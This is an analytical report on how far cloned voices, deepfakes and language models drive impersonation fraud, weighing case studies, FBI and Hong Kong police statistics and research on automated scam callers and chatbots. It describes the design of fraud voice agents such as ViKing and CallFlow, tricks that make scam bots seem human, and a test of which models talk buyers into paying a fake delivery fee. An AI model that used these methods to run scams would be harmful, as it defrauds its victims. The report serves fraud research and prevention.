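In the Hong Kong case of May 2024, a WhatsApp message from a supposed chief financial officer in Britain led to a video conference, during which the fake boss gave the payment instruction. Because the video provided both the apparent proof of identity and the instruction, it seems to have mattered more than the video at Arup, where much of the instruction came by message. But the Hong Kong Government did not report whether the employee had any doubts beforehand, and a trusting employee might have paid because of the message alone.

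The finance director defrauded in Singapore in 2025 was already cooperating with the fraudsters before he saw a deepfake. On 24 March he received a WhatsApp message about a confidential restructuring from someone posing as the chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer then called to stress its importance, and he signed a non-disclosure agreement. The fraudsters moved the video conference forward by a day, to 25 March, which gave him less time to ask questions. He transferred more than US$499,000 on 26 March, after the conference and further correspondence with the "lawyer". The conference may have overcome his last doubts, or he may already have been convinced. He realised it was a fraud the next day, when the criminals asked for another US$1.4 million, and his quick call to the bank allowed police in Singapore and Hong Kong to secure all the money he had sent.

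The British energy firm's director also paid once and refused a second time. According to The Wall Street Journal, he became suspicious because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the new call came from an Austrian number. The NZ Herald adds that he phoned his real boss, and that the impostor called while the two were talking. The voice had been good enough the first time and there is no indication that it got worse, but the director now had more reason to check.

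A failed attempt can show that a generator was not sufficient for a fraud, but not that one was necessary, since there was no success to explain. The Ferrari executive already had reason to suspect the call, which came from an unfamiliar number and involved a strange request, when he asked the caller which book Vigna had recently recommended to him. The caller hung up. However good the voice was, the caller also needed a fact that only Vigna and the executive knew.

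### Masks, typed messages and false lawyers

A fraud committed before live deepfakes were practical is evidence that fraudsters can replace a generator. In 2015 and 2016, fraudsters impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, on video calls. One of them sat behind an official-looking desk in a dark suit and a silicone mask of the minister. DW's *France* (2020) reports that one Turkish businessman sent US$47 million, believing that he was paying a ransom for journalists held in Syria. He lost almost twice as much as Arup did.

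The group using the masks deceived three of the more than 150 targets it approached, according to an AFP report carried by Nordot. BBC's *The fake French minister in a silicone mask who stole millions* puts the total taken at an estimated €80 million, so the fraud was very profitable despite a success rate of about 2%. There is no comparable rate for deepfakes. A minister was probably easier to imitate than a close colleague, since most of the targets would have known his face mainly from television. A mask would be a poor substitute for a deepfake if the victim had to recognise several people from the finance department. Performers and props could therefore replace a generator in some frauds, but with more work and a greater risk of detection.

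Fraudsters also mix generated and ordinary impersonation within one attempt. In May 2024, the press reported a failed fraud against the advertising group WPP. Lepido describes it as a deepfake that imitated the chief executive, Mark Read, on a Teams call. TechRadar's *Top WPP advertising executive hit by scammers using voice cloning attack*, which draws on Read's letter to staff, gives a different account. The fraudsters used a public photograph of Read for a false WhatsApp account, then impersonated him off camera by typing in the call's chat. By this account, they used a cloned voice and YouTube footage of another senior executive, but needed no generator to impersonate Read.

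Fraudsters can also avoid the difficult part of an impersonation by using a false lawyer. False lawyers were involved in both Singapore video cases, and the messages to the Ferrari executive promised a lawyer with a non-disclosure agreement. Swiss NCSC's *Week 4* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's cyber security centre, explains that employees know how their boss talks and writes but have little or nothing to compare an unfamiliar lawyer with, so the impostor can be less convincing. In the 2026 Singapore case, the recorded conference showed familiar faces, and someone posing as a lawyer then contacted the victim separately and persuaded him to pay. Fraudsters who divide the work this way need only a short fake, which they can prepare in advance, and an ordinary confidence trickster can handle the conversation.

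The same bulletin suggests that voice is the more common form of generated proof. It reports that a company in the canton of Schwyz lost several million francs to a fraud using cloned voices in calls and messages. Manipulated video conferences, by contrast, seemed too complex for widespread use and were "probably still in the experimental stage". The Singapore conference four months later brought in millions, but it was a recording with visible faults, so it does not contradict the Swiss view that live video is difficult.

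### Deepfakes or ordinary deception

One of two common explanations for these losses is that the deepfake was decisive. Online fraud losses in Hong Kong rose by 37% in the first five months of 2024, and a police insider quoted in *Hong Kong police reveal small rise in number of online scams* (Lo, 2024) attributed part of the rise to the Arup theft and the May case. In 2019, Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, told The Wall Street Journal that a video call with a chief executive's voice and familiar expressions would leave a victim without "any doubts at all".

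The better argument for this view is that a deepfake can defeat the check that would expose a fraud, as well as make the fraud more realistic. Employees have long been trained to suspect unexpected emails, and speaking to the sender is the natural way to confirm one. The Arup employee apparently took the faked video conference as that confirmation, and so as a reason to pay.

The other explanation is that ordinary deception and weak payment checks were decisive. Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security firm Symantec quoted by the NZ Herald, said that some cloned voices would not fool a calm listener. Thieves made up for this by setting deadlines, exploiting employees' deference to the boss and making excuses for the bad sound, such as being in a lift or a car. In *Euler Hermes Group Deepfake Forensic Analysis*, Lanier (2025) argues that proper verification would have stopped the 2019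 payment.

Large thefts by email alone support this explanation. In July 2024, a Singapore commodity firm sent US$42.3 million to a fake supplier whose email address differed slightly in spelling from the real supplier's (INTERPOL, *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*, 2024). In April 2026, another Singapore commodity firm lost US$6.6 million to a fraud that used a supplier's email address with two letters swapped (Singapore Police Force, 2026).

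These comparisons are imperfect. A supplier changing its bank details is routine, and both payments could pass as normal business, whereas the Arup employee had to accept secret transactions on the word of one executive. A closer match is a fraud against a Singapore investment banking firm in September 2024. The Star (2024) reports that a text message and an email from a false chief executive, with a confidential pretext, led an employee to start transfers of about US$6.66 million, more than ten times the loss in the Singapore video case six months later. The case shows that some employees will make a secret payment for a boss they have neither seen nor heard, but the Arup employee's doubts about the email suggest that he would not have done so.

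The two explanations are compatible, because a fraud can need both a convincing fake and a missing check. At Arup, removing the video would probably have stopped the payment, and so would a call to the head office on a known number. But the call is harder to get round. If one cloning program becomes unavailable, fraudsters can look for another, hire a mimic or choose a more trusting victim. A call to the real executive works against cloned voices, silicone masks and misspelled addresses, as long as the employee makes the call and the number doesn't come from the fraudster. Requiring a second person's approval is also good protection, but weaker if both people attended the same false meeting.

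The Hong Kong police insider's remark therefore doesn't establish how much of the loss depended on generators. The two deepfake cases accounted for HK$204 million, roughly a third of the increase in losses. That figure is the total stolen in frauds where the police found a deepfake. The loss that depended on generators is smaller if either victim would have paid anyway, or if the fraudsters would have taken the money another way.

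## How much reported fraud involves cloned voices and faces

Individual cases can show how a deepfake contributed to a theft, but not how common such thefts are. The best evidence of their frequency comes from crime statistics, mainly those of the FBI and the Hong Kong police. Both agencies record at most whether a fraud involved AI, and do not try to establish whether it would have failed otherwise.

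### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) referred to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The FBI had not counted AI-related crime in its annual report before, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so there is no earlier figure to measure growth from.

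The table covers the crimes most relevant to impersonation. The last column compares AI-related losses with total reported losses from the same crime.

| Crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of that crime's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical and customer support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
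| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, so the overall figure of 4.3% mostly reflects one crime. The FBI describes two ways investment fraudsters use AI. They generate thousands of different conversations with potential victims, which a language model can do, and they fake endorsements with the voices and faces of celebrities or executives, which requires a voice or video generator. The FBI does not report how much of the $632 million was lost to each.

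Four of the other crimes in the table depend on pretending to be somebody else: business email compromise, support fraud, confidence and romance fraud, and government impersonation. Together they cost victims $6.9 billion in 2025. Complaints that mention AI account for $76 million of that, or 1.1%.

A theft like Arup's would count as business email compromise, which the FBI defines broadly enough to include fraud by telephone and in virtual meetings. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about this crime (about 0.5%) mentioned AI. One theft the size of Arup's would equal about 85% of the combined losses from those 135 complaints, and adding it to the 2025 figures would raise the AI-related share of business email compromise losses from 1.0% to 1.8%. With so few complaints, the AI-related total for any year depends heavily on whether one very large theft took place and whether the company reported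 it to the FBI.

The average loss in these 135 complaints was $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise in general. Criminals may be reserving cloned voices for richer targets, or one or two large thefts could have raised the average. The difference could also arise because companies that lose a lot of money have more reason to hire investigators, who may find signs of AI.

The smallest figure is for distress scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in an emergency. The FBI puts the losses at just over $5 million, about 0.02% of all reported losses and a fifth of what Arup lost in one theft. The figure appears in a passage about voice cloning, but it is not entirely clear whether it covers all distress scams or only calls with a suspected clone. iTnews takes it to cover only suspected clones and treats the $5 million as separate from the $19 million for confidence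 and romance fraud. The $5 million is more likely to be part of the $19 million, because the FBI classes grandparent scams as confidence fraud and assigns each complaint only one crime type.

The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime is also incomplete. It covers 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses, but leaves out another 8,868 complaints and $95 million without explanation. Even if all $95 million came from business email compromise, AI-related complaints would account for only about 4% of that crime's losses.

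### What counts as AI-related

The FBI calls a complaint "AI Related" if the information reported refers to AI. A complaint from someone cheated by a bogus trading program advertised as "AI-powered" would qualify even if the criminals had used no AI. The investment figure may therefore include money lost without any generated text, voices or faces. The employment figure also includes cases other than impersonation for money, in which job applicants may have disguised their voices in online interviews. The FBI believes these applicants generally wanted access to a company's network.

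The FBI is more concerned about the opposite error, that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. It takes the total cost of investment fraud, more than $8 billion, as proof. The FBI may well be right, but the figures do not show it, because the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion would be the same if the criminals in the remaining cases had used no AI. iTnews repeats the inference and describes the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, although a complaint needs only to mention AI to be counted.

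The reasons to expect under-reporting are better. People often fail to recognise that a voice is cloned, as the listening experiments found, and an email written by a language model may contain nothing unusual. Some victims never complain to anyone. The FBI says its ransomware figures leave out attacks that companies report directly to its field offices, and the same is probably true of large payment frauds.

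Victims probably leave generated text out of their reports more often than generated speech. Someone who paid after a call from their boss will later learn that the boss never called, and will then have an obvious reason to suspect a cloned voice, even if none was used. People who paid after a well-written email have no similar reason to suspect a language model.

The FBI's label combines fraud that uses language models with fraud that uses voice cloners. For business email compromise, the FBI's examples are chatbot-written emails in an executive's name and cloned voices used to request a payment, but it gives no separate figure for either. The statistics therefore can't show which technology contributes more to fraud, and dividing cases by what victims noticed would probably overstate the share involving voice cloners.

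### Hong Kong's deepfake cases

The Hong Kong police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023, and the numbers are tiny. The table compares them with the yearly totals for technology crime, a category that includes online fraud, online blackmail and hacking. The totals come from the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Background brief on safeguarding information security* (2026).

| Period | Deepfake fraud cases | Money involved | All technology crimes |
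|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | HK$200,000 | 34,112 |
| 2024 | 3 from January to November | about HK$564 million | 33,903 in the full year |
| 2025 | at least 1, with no full count | HK$145 million in the known case | 31,571 |
| January to May 2026 | 0 | none | 11,565 |

In the 2023 case, according to the Hong Kong Government, a syndicate was suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. The police arrested nine people. The three cases from 2024 are Arup, the smaller video conference fraud in May, and the online dating syndicate that the police broke up in October. The dating syndicate's case involved more than HK$360 million, well over half of the year's total. The Hong Kong Government gave these figures in mid-December 2024, so they exclude any December cases.

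The entry for 2025 is a minimum because it covers only the HK$145 million theft that The Standard reported, in which fraudsters redirected virtual asset transfers. Hong Kong Legislative Council papers give the number of technology crimes in 2025 and the losses from them, but not how many involved deepfakes.

Hong Kong reports far fewer cases than the American rate would imply. If complaints there mentioned AI as often as complaints to the FBI do, about 960 of the city's 43,212 frauds in 2025 would have included a mention of it. The police counted three deepfake cases in eleven months of 2024. Most of this difference probably comes from the method of counting. The FBI counts any complaint that refers to AI, whereas Hong Kong counts only deepfakes, and its published cases are ones in which the police concluded or suspected that criminals had used one. Hong Kong also counts the dating syndicate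 as one case, although it had victims in Hong Kong, mainland China and other parts of Asia, whereas the FBI would count each victim who complained.

A narrow count of deepfake fraud can miss losses that begin with a false endorsement. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the Hong Kong police found or received reports of 21 deepfake videos of officials or celebrities, but nobody reported losing money as a direct result. Online investment fraud cost people in Hong Kong about HK$2.3 billion in 2024, according to *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, a review by the police force's Anti-Deception Coordination Centre. Some of those victims may have first seen a fake video, then spent weeks talking to a supposed adviser before losing their money, and neither they nor the police would necessarily connect the loss with the video. The police figures are also compatible with the videos having persuaded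 very few people.

### Cloned voices in the Hong Kong figures

Hong Kong's count of zero deepfake cases for January to May 2026 may leave out voice cloning. In its written reply of June 2024, the Government defined a deepfake as the use of deep learning to "synthesise images". If the police apply that definition strictly, they would not count a telephone fraud that used a cloned voice as a deepfake case.

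The count of zero deepfakes for January to May 2026 also appears in a paragraph about technology crime, and the published breakdown of technology crime has no heading for telephone fraud. The police report telephone fraud separately and recorded 8,621 cases in 2025. Yau (2026), in *Hong Kong police arrest 61 in crackdown on phone scams as cases surge 46%*, reports 3,766 cases for the first five months of 2026. It is unclear whether anyone checked those calls for cloned voices.

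香港中通社's *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026), a report by a Hong Kong news agency, describes a fraud from July 2026 in which thieves took over a man's WhatsApp account and sent voice messages to his child. The voice and manner of speaking seemed so much like the father's that the child made repeated transfers, losing more than HK$10 million. The police warned that fraudsters may use AI to imitate voices, but did not say they had found a cloned voice in this case. They discussed it as one of more than 150 WhatsApp account thefts in two weeks. The fraud may well have depended on a cloned voice, but it could easily enter the statistics as a stolen account.

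When a crime fits several categories, AI is rarely the natural one for police to record it under. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11* (July 2026), a reply to a legislator's question about blackmail with AI-generated material, reported 2,143 blackmail cases in total since January 2025 but gave no breakdown by AI use. The police do not keep one because they regard AI as a tool for committing blackmail, not a category of crime. This is sensible, since the offence is the same whatever the tool, but it means fraud is an exception in having any deepfake count.

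### Rare large thefts and common small ones

A few deepfake cases can still account for a noticeable share of the money stolen. Hong Kong recorded 32,142 frauds in the first nine months of 2025, with an average loss of about HK$175,000. The theft of HK$145 million was equivalent to more than 800 average frauds, or 2.6% of the money lost.

Totals dominated by single thefts are also very unstable. Lo reported that the number of online frauds in Hong Kong rose by 113, less than 1%, in the first five months of 2024, while losses rose to HK$2.2 billion. The Arup and May cases made up about 9% of those losses. In the same five months of 2026, recorded deepfakes accounted for none of the losses from technology crime. Because a year normally contains only one to three known cases, we can't tell from either period whether deepfakes are becoming a major part of online fraud or disappearing from it.

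The common frauds follow a different pattern. Hong Kong's Information Services Department's *首三季罪案升2.1%* (2026) reports 34,679 frauds from January to September 2026, up 7.9% from the same period of 2025, with losses of HK$6.02 billion. Tang, the Secretary for Security, attributed the rise mainly to a wave of telephone fraud in August and September. In about 80% of those calls, the fraudster posed as a customer service agent. Some callers claimed to work for a delivery company and directed people to a fake banking website. Others promised a refund, had the victim install malicious software, then told them to hold a bank card against the phone so the thieves could charge it remotely.

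None of this requires a cloned voice because, as with the false lawyers, the victim has never heard the real person speak. The gang might still save money by replacing its callers with generated voices, which would not need to copy anyone in particular.

Scammers can sometimes pretend to be a relative without imitating the relative's voice. The police operation that Yau describes dealt with 54 cases and losses of over HK$31 million, mostly from "guess who I am" calls, in which the caller asks the victim to guess who is speaking and then adopts whatever name the victim suggests. Because the victim already expects to hear that person, the caller has less need for a cloned voice. According to the ADCC, this type of fraud rose by 58% in 2025 and was a particular problem among elderly people. Some of the callers may have used cloned voices, but the increase is not evidence that they did, because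 the method worked long before cloning software existed.

In the United States, too, most losses come from frauds that do not require cloning a known person's voice or face. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI says organised groups in Southeast Asia commit most of it, using trafficked workers. The fraudsters usually approach victims through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps, and show them false profits until they try to withdraw their money.

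### Reports of tenfold growth

Claims about deepfake fraud often give a growth rate instead of a number of cases. The legislator whose question prompted the June 2024 reply cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold increase in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of that year. The police recorded one case in that quarter and none in the same quarter of 2023.

The question did not identify the study or what it counted, so the study may have measured something other than completed frauds. Companies that sell identity checks or deepfake detection publish many figures of this kind. They typically count suspicious attempts to get past their own customers' checks, such as someone presenting a false face to open an account. These counts include failed attempts, which cost the customer nothing, and may miss successful ones.

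A growth rate also doesn't show the starting point. A tenfold increase could be from 2 attempts to 20 or from 20,000 to 200,000. The number can rise because the company has gained customers, moved into a new country or improved its software, even if criminals haven't changed what they do. False alarms can inflate it further. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of a million genuine users, it produces 10,000 apparent deepfakes, which could easily outnumber the real ones.

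The sellers have a commercial interest in alarming figures, but the figures may still be accurate. Their data could be valuable because they see attempts that never reach the police. A growth rate would be useful as evidence of fraud only if it came with the number of attempts, the number of people checked, the method of confirming a fake and the money lost. Without these, it is weaker evidence than even the FBI's loose count, which is based on people who reported a crime and includes the amounts they lost.

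### How large the share could be

Losses in FBI complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. Cloned voices and faces must account for only part of that amount, because the FBI describes many other uses of AI in these complaints. The only losses it links specifically to voice cloning are those from distress scams, which come to about $5 million. These two figures are so far apart that any estimate between them would be a guess.

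In Hong Kong, recorded deepfake cases involved about 6% of the HK$9.2 billion lost to fraud in 2024. This figure overstates local losses because some of the dating syndicate's victims lived elsewhere. Without the syndicate, the share is about 2%.

These limits apply only to what victims mentioned or police identified, so the real share could be larger. But if AI were involved in half of business email compromise losses, victims would have to have missed it, or left it out of their complaints, in 98% of the losses that involved it. That is conceivable for generated text, which victims may have no way to notice, but harder to believe for cloned voices and faces. A company that paid because of a call or a video meeting would normally describe it in its complaint, and after several years of publicity about deepfakes, would probably mention the possibility of AI.

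To remove the uncertainty, investigators would need to examine the surviving messages, recordings and seized computers from a random sample of frauds, including those in which nobody had mentioned AI, rather than collect more complaints of the same kind. Many calls leave no recording, so some cases would be impossible to classify even in a careful sample. The sample would also show only how often criminals used a generator, not how often they needed one.

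## What language models add to impersonation fraud

Cloned voices and faces help fraudsters mainly when a victim wants proof of who is calling. Language models can help at almost every other stage before the payment, including researching the victim, writing the first message in the victim's own language, answering questions for weeks and drafting the payment instructions. Most reported fraud does not involve imitating anyone the victim knows, so there is a good case that language models matter more to fraud than voice-cloning tools do.

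Fraud gangs already have thousands of workers who decide what to say to victims, which weakens the case that language models add to impersonation fraud. A model makes a difference only if it is cheaper than a human fraudster, more persuasive, or able to do something the fraudster can't, such as write fluent Cantonese. The evidence that models lower costs and add languages is stronger than the evidence that they are more persuasive.

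### Researching a target and writing the first message

Spear phishing means sending a deceptive message written for one particular person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested emails on 101 people in four groups. An automated tool that researched each recipient and wrote the email persuaded 54% of recipients to click a link, the same rate as human experts. With a human involved, the tool's rate was 56%, but with about 25 people per group the difference is less than one person. In the control group, 12% clicked. The tool's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases.

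Clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending money, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people would pay. They do suggest that a program can match a skilled person in the early stages of a fraud, which mainly require time. The journal article is from June 2026, but the researchers first released their results in late 2024, so any model they used is now about two years old, and a fraudster would not need one of today's frontier models to repeat the experiment.

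### How a voice agent holds a telephone call

A voice agent holds a live call using a language model to write replies and a speech generator to speak them. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built one called ViKing to study vishing, or phishing by telephone (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024).

ViKing's speech recogniser transcribes what the other person says and detects when they stop talking. The program adds the transcript to a record of the call and sends it to the language model, along with standing instructions that give the caller a name, a purpose, a tone and a life story. The model writes a reply, and a speech generator reads it aloud. To shorten the pause, the generator starts on the first words while the model writes the rest. The process repeats until somebody hangs up or the model produces a preset phrase that ends the call.

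The security company Group-IB found the same design in CallFlow, a criminal product aimed at customers of Mexican banks.

| Part | Job | ViKing | CallFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Turns the victim's speech into text | Google Speech to Text | OpenAI's Whisper |
| Language model | Writes the caller's replies | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
| Speech generator | Speaks the replies | ElevenLabs, ready-made voice | ElevenLabs, a voice called "carolina" |

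The language model provides most of the persuasion because it generates the pretext, the answers to objections and the requests for information. The speech generator can make the caller sound like a particular person, but only if it copies a voice the victim knows. Neither of these systems copied a known voice. CallFlow's caller was an invented bank employee named Carolina, so the victim had no real person to compare her with.

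An operator who wanted to impersonate a relative could replace the ready-made voice with a clone without changing the rest of the system. The language model would then have to talk like that relative, and it would still be unable to answer a question like the one that exposed the Ferrari impostor.

A voice can persuade as well as convey identity, since a warm or frightened tone can make the same words more convincing. A generated voice can also help a fraudster without any conversation. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* describes "press 1" scams, in which a recorded warning that appears to come from a bank tells people to press a key to resolve a problem with their account. According to the firm Mirage Security, the platform behind these calls misused ElevenLabs to produce the speech. The recording needs no language model because its only purpose is to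 identify people worried enough to press the key.

### Experiments with automated calls

The earliest experiments used models that are now obsolete. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, a voice and control of a web browser. They tried five scams five times each, including taking over a bank account and posing as the tax authority to obtain a gift card. Nine of the 25 attempts (36%) succeeded. In the successful bank fraud, the agent took 26 actions on the bank's real website in about three minutes. It entered the password the "victim" had given it, asked for the security code, then transferred the money.

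The experiment tested whether the agent could listen, remember its task and operate a website. It did not test persuasion, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, because the victim was a researcher pretending to be credulous. Many failures came from misheard passwords and usernames, and others from complicated web pages. Speech recognition and web navigation have both improved a great deal since 2024, so the 36% success rate is now mainly of historical interest.

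Figueiredo and colleagues tested whether ViKing, an automated caller, could persuade people to disclose sensitive information by phone. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls from ViKing without being told it was a machine. In one of the calls, ViKing tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number, all of them fictitious. It succeeded with 124 people (52%). The rate was 77% among those told only to behave professionally, and 33% among those told that the company had already suffered telephone attacks and that employees had to protect its information. A successful attack cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

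The participants were playing an obliging employee and had no money or secrets of their own at stake, so the rates would probably be lower in real life. The study also had no human callers to compare with ViKing. The fall from 77% to 33% is more informative than either figure alone, because all the groups did the same role-play and only the warnings differed.

Model quality mattered at the time. Figueiredo and colleagues tried several models, including Meta's Llama and some of its derivatives, and preferred OpenAI's for their speed and fluency. GPT-4-Turbo was also far better than the alternatives at recognising when to end a call. CallFlow's developer later chose GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, for much the same job.

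The largest recent study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 4,100 American adults about scam calls they imagined receiving. They heard a recording or read a transcript of a call and said whether they would comply. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might. The highest figure was 36%, for calls impersonating a relative in distress.

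That call used a cloned voice, but everyone assigned to it heard the same recording, so nobody could have recognised their own sister. The result therefore reflects the appeal of the story and how the voice told it. A clone of the listener's real sister might have been more convincing, or less so if it made small mistakes that only family would notice. The best predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive they found the caller. Some of the artificial voices scored about as well as human ones, and Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main present danger is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion.

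The economic argument depends heavily on its assumptions, which *The AI Fraud Factory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) sets out. It assumes that a human caller earns the average American wage of $34.55 an hour and makes 12 calls an hour, and that 0.6% of the people persuaded go on to pay, losing $450 each. On these figures, the human operation loses about $27 an hour, while some of the AI systems make a small profit.

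A caller who is paid $34.55 an hour and loses the criminal $27 an hour brings in about $7.50 an hour. Anyone who can hire callers for less than that can already make a profit, and criminals who use forced labour may pay far less. If 6% of persuaded people paid instead of 0.6%, human callers would make money even at American wages. The calculation is therefore most relevant to a criminal who works alone in a rich country and could not otherwise afford staff.

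### Weeks of conversation

Romance-baiting fraudsters spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text before they propose a fake investment. They usually pose as an invented person, so they gain the victim's trust through the long conversation, whereas other frauds use a cloned voice to gain it.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with human operators in a simulated scam. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers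 also reported more trust in the program.

The sample is tiny, and the two requests differed, with the program recommending a productivity app and the human a puzzle app. The human partners were chatting as part of their jobs, without a real scammer's experience or desperation. The volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The experiment is decent evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, but it does not show that such a model would take more money than a practised fraudster.

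Much of the realism came from ordinary code around the models, which delayed replies, split long messages into short ones, added typing errors and summarised each day's conversation so that the model could refer back to it. A criminal could use the same code with a cheaper model.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one company division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of the workers handled first contact and trust-building, mostly by text and from scripts. The paper's summary presents this figure as the share of "scam labor" in general, but it comes from that one division.

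From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in messages to improve the tone, translate them into languages such as Arabic or Portuguese, or get a suggested reply. Short video calls with a swapped face were also routinely used to "verify" the invented person, but far more of the daily work involved language models than deepfakes.

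Nobody described a fully automated scam. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than paying a developer for each use of its model, and that managers kept the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, for their most skilled staff. Model prices have fallen, so the cost comparison may already be out of date, but managers' reluctance to trust a machine with the most valuable conversations may last longer.

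### What fraudsters have been found using

OpenAI's reports support the view that language models serve as a writing aid within an existing business. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts in Cambodia that translated and wrote comments for a romance-baiting network. *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working, not building new ones around it.

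More automated schemes have also appeared. Anthropic (2025) reported a romance scam bot that ran on AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia and combined manual use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. OpenAI considered this combination unusual.

The most recent large case is closer to ordinary impersonation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that posed as law enforcement and ran investment, romance and gambling schemes. Its members used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations, write promotional material and help with internal administration (Bîzgă, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*). None of these tasks requires a frontier model.

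Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, similarly lists scams and fraud among seven kinds of misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that its more capable Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which concerned copying a model's abilities, not fraud. Fraudsters may not have needed the stronger models, but price, limited access or better safeguards could also explain the models' absence from the fraud cases.

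Developers can report only what happens on their own services. Their reports can show that fraudsters use hosted models, but not that they depend on them, because a gang could be using an open-weight model as well. The reports also rarely establish how much money fraudsters stole with AI's help. OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Even if the ratio is right, it doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more loss than it causes, because one scammer can use a single script on thousands of people.

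Bank investigators have found software that combines these tools. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated Editone, an app used in scam compounds. The operator loads a profile of the victim and an invented persona, and the app drafts replies to suit both. It also has built-in voice cloning (Witts, 2026, *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*). Another app tracks victims as a sales department tracks customers and sets daily contact targets, with punishments for workers who miss them. Huber stressed that these tools help a person run the scam rather than automate it.

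With Editone, a worker who already has a victim's trust can add a voice message without finding or learning a separate program. This could make cloned voices more common even in frauds that do not need them. Witts does not name a language model behind the app, but compound workers were already using ChatGPT in 2024 to draft replies from a profile and a chat history.

Other packages rely less on language. Huber also showed ProKYC, which *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026) describes as a kit for defeating identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. It produces a forged passport and a matching video of a nonexistent person turning their head as the check requires. Such a kit may help fraudsters open the account that receives the money.

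CallFlow goes furthest towards replacing the worker. Group-IB learned how it was built from code that its developer had left exposed, and found a control panel with campaigns against several banks. The system could make 30 calls at once by default, while a manager listened in. Group-IB writes that most victims could not tell the caller from a person, but it gives no test of this or figure for money stolen through the calls. The panel shows that a criminal had built a voice agent and prepared to use it on a large scale, which the 2024 experiments could not show, but the agent's success rate is unknown.

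### Whether a small open-weight model would do

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) is the best direct comparison of current models. Squire instructed ten models to play an online seller who offers free patio furniture and tries to get the buyer to pay a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance, a common scam in which the furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, in one of four versions that ranged from credulous to guarded. Each model had 120 conversations, and the buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200, usually by the third exchange.

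The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | Parameters downloadable? | Buyer paid, of 120 | Guarded buyer paid, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 104 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 99 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | No | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 78 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 25 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | No | 0 | 0 |

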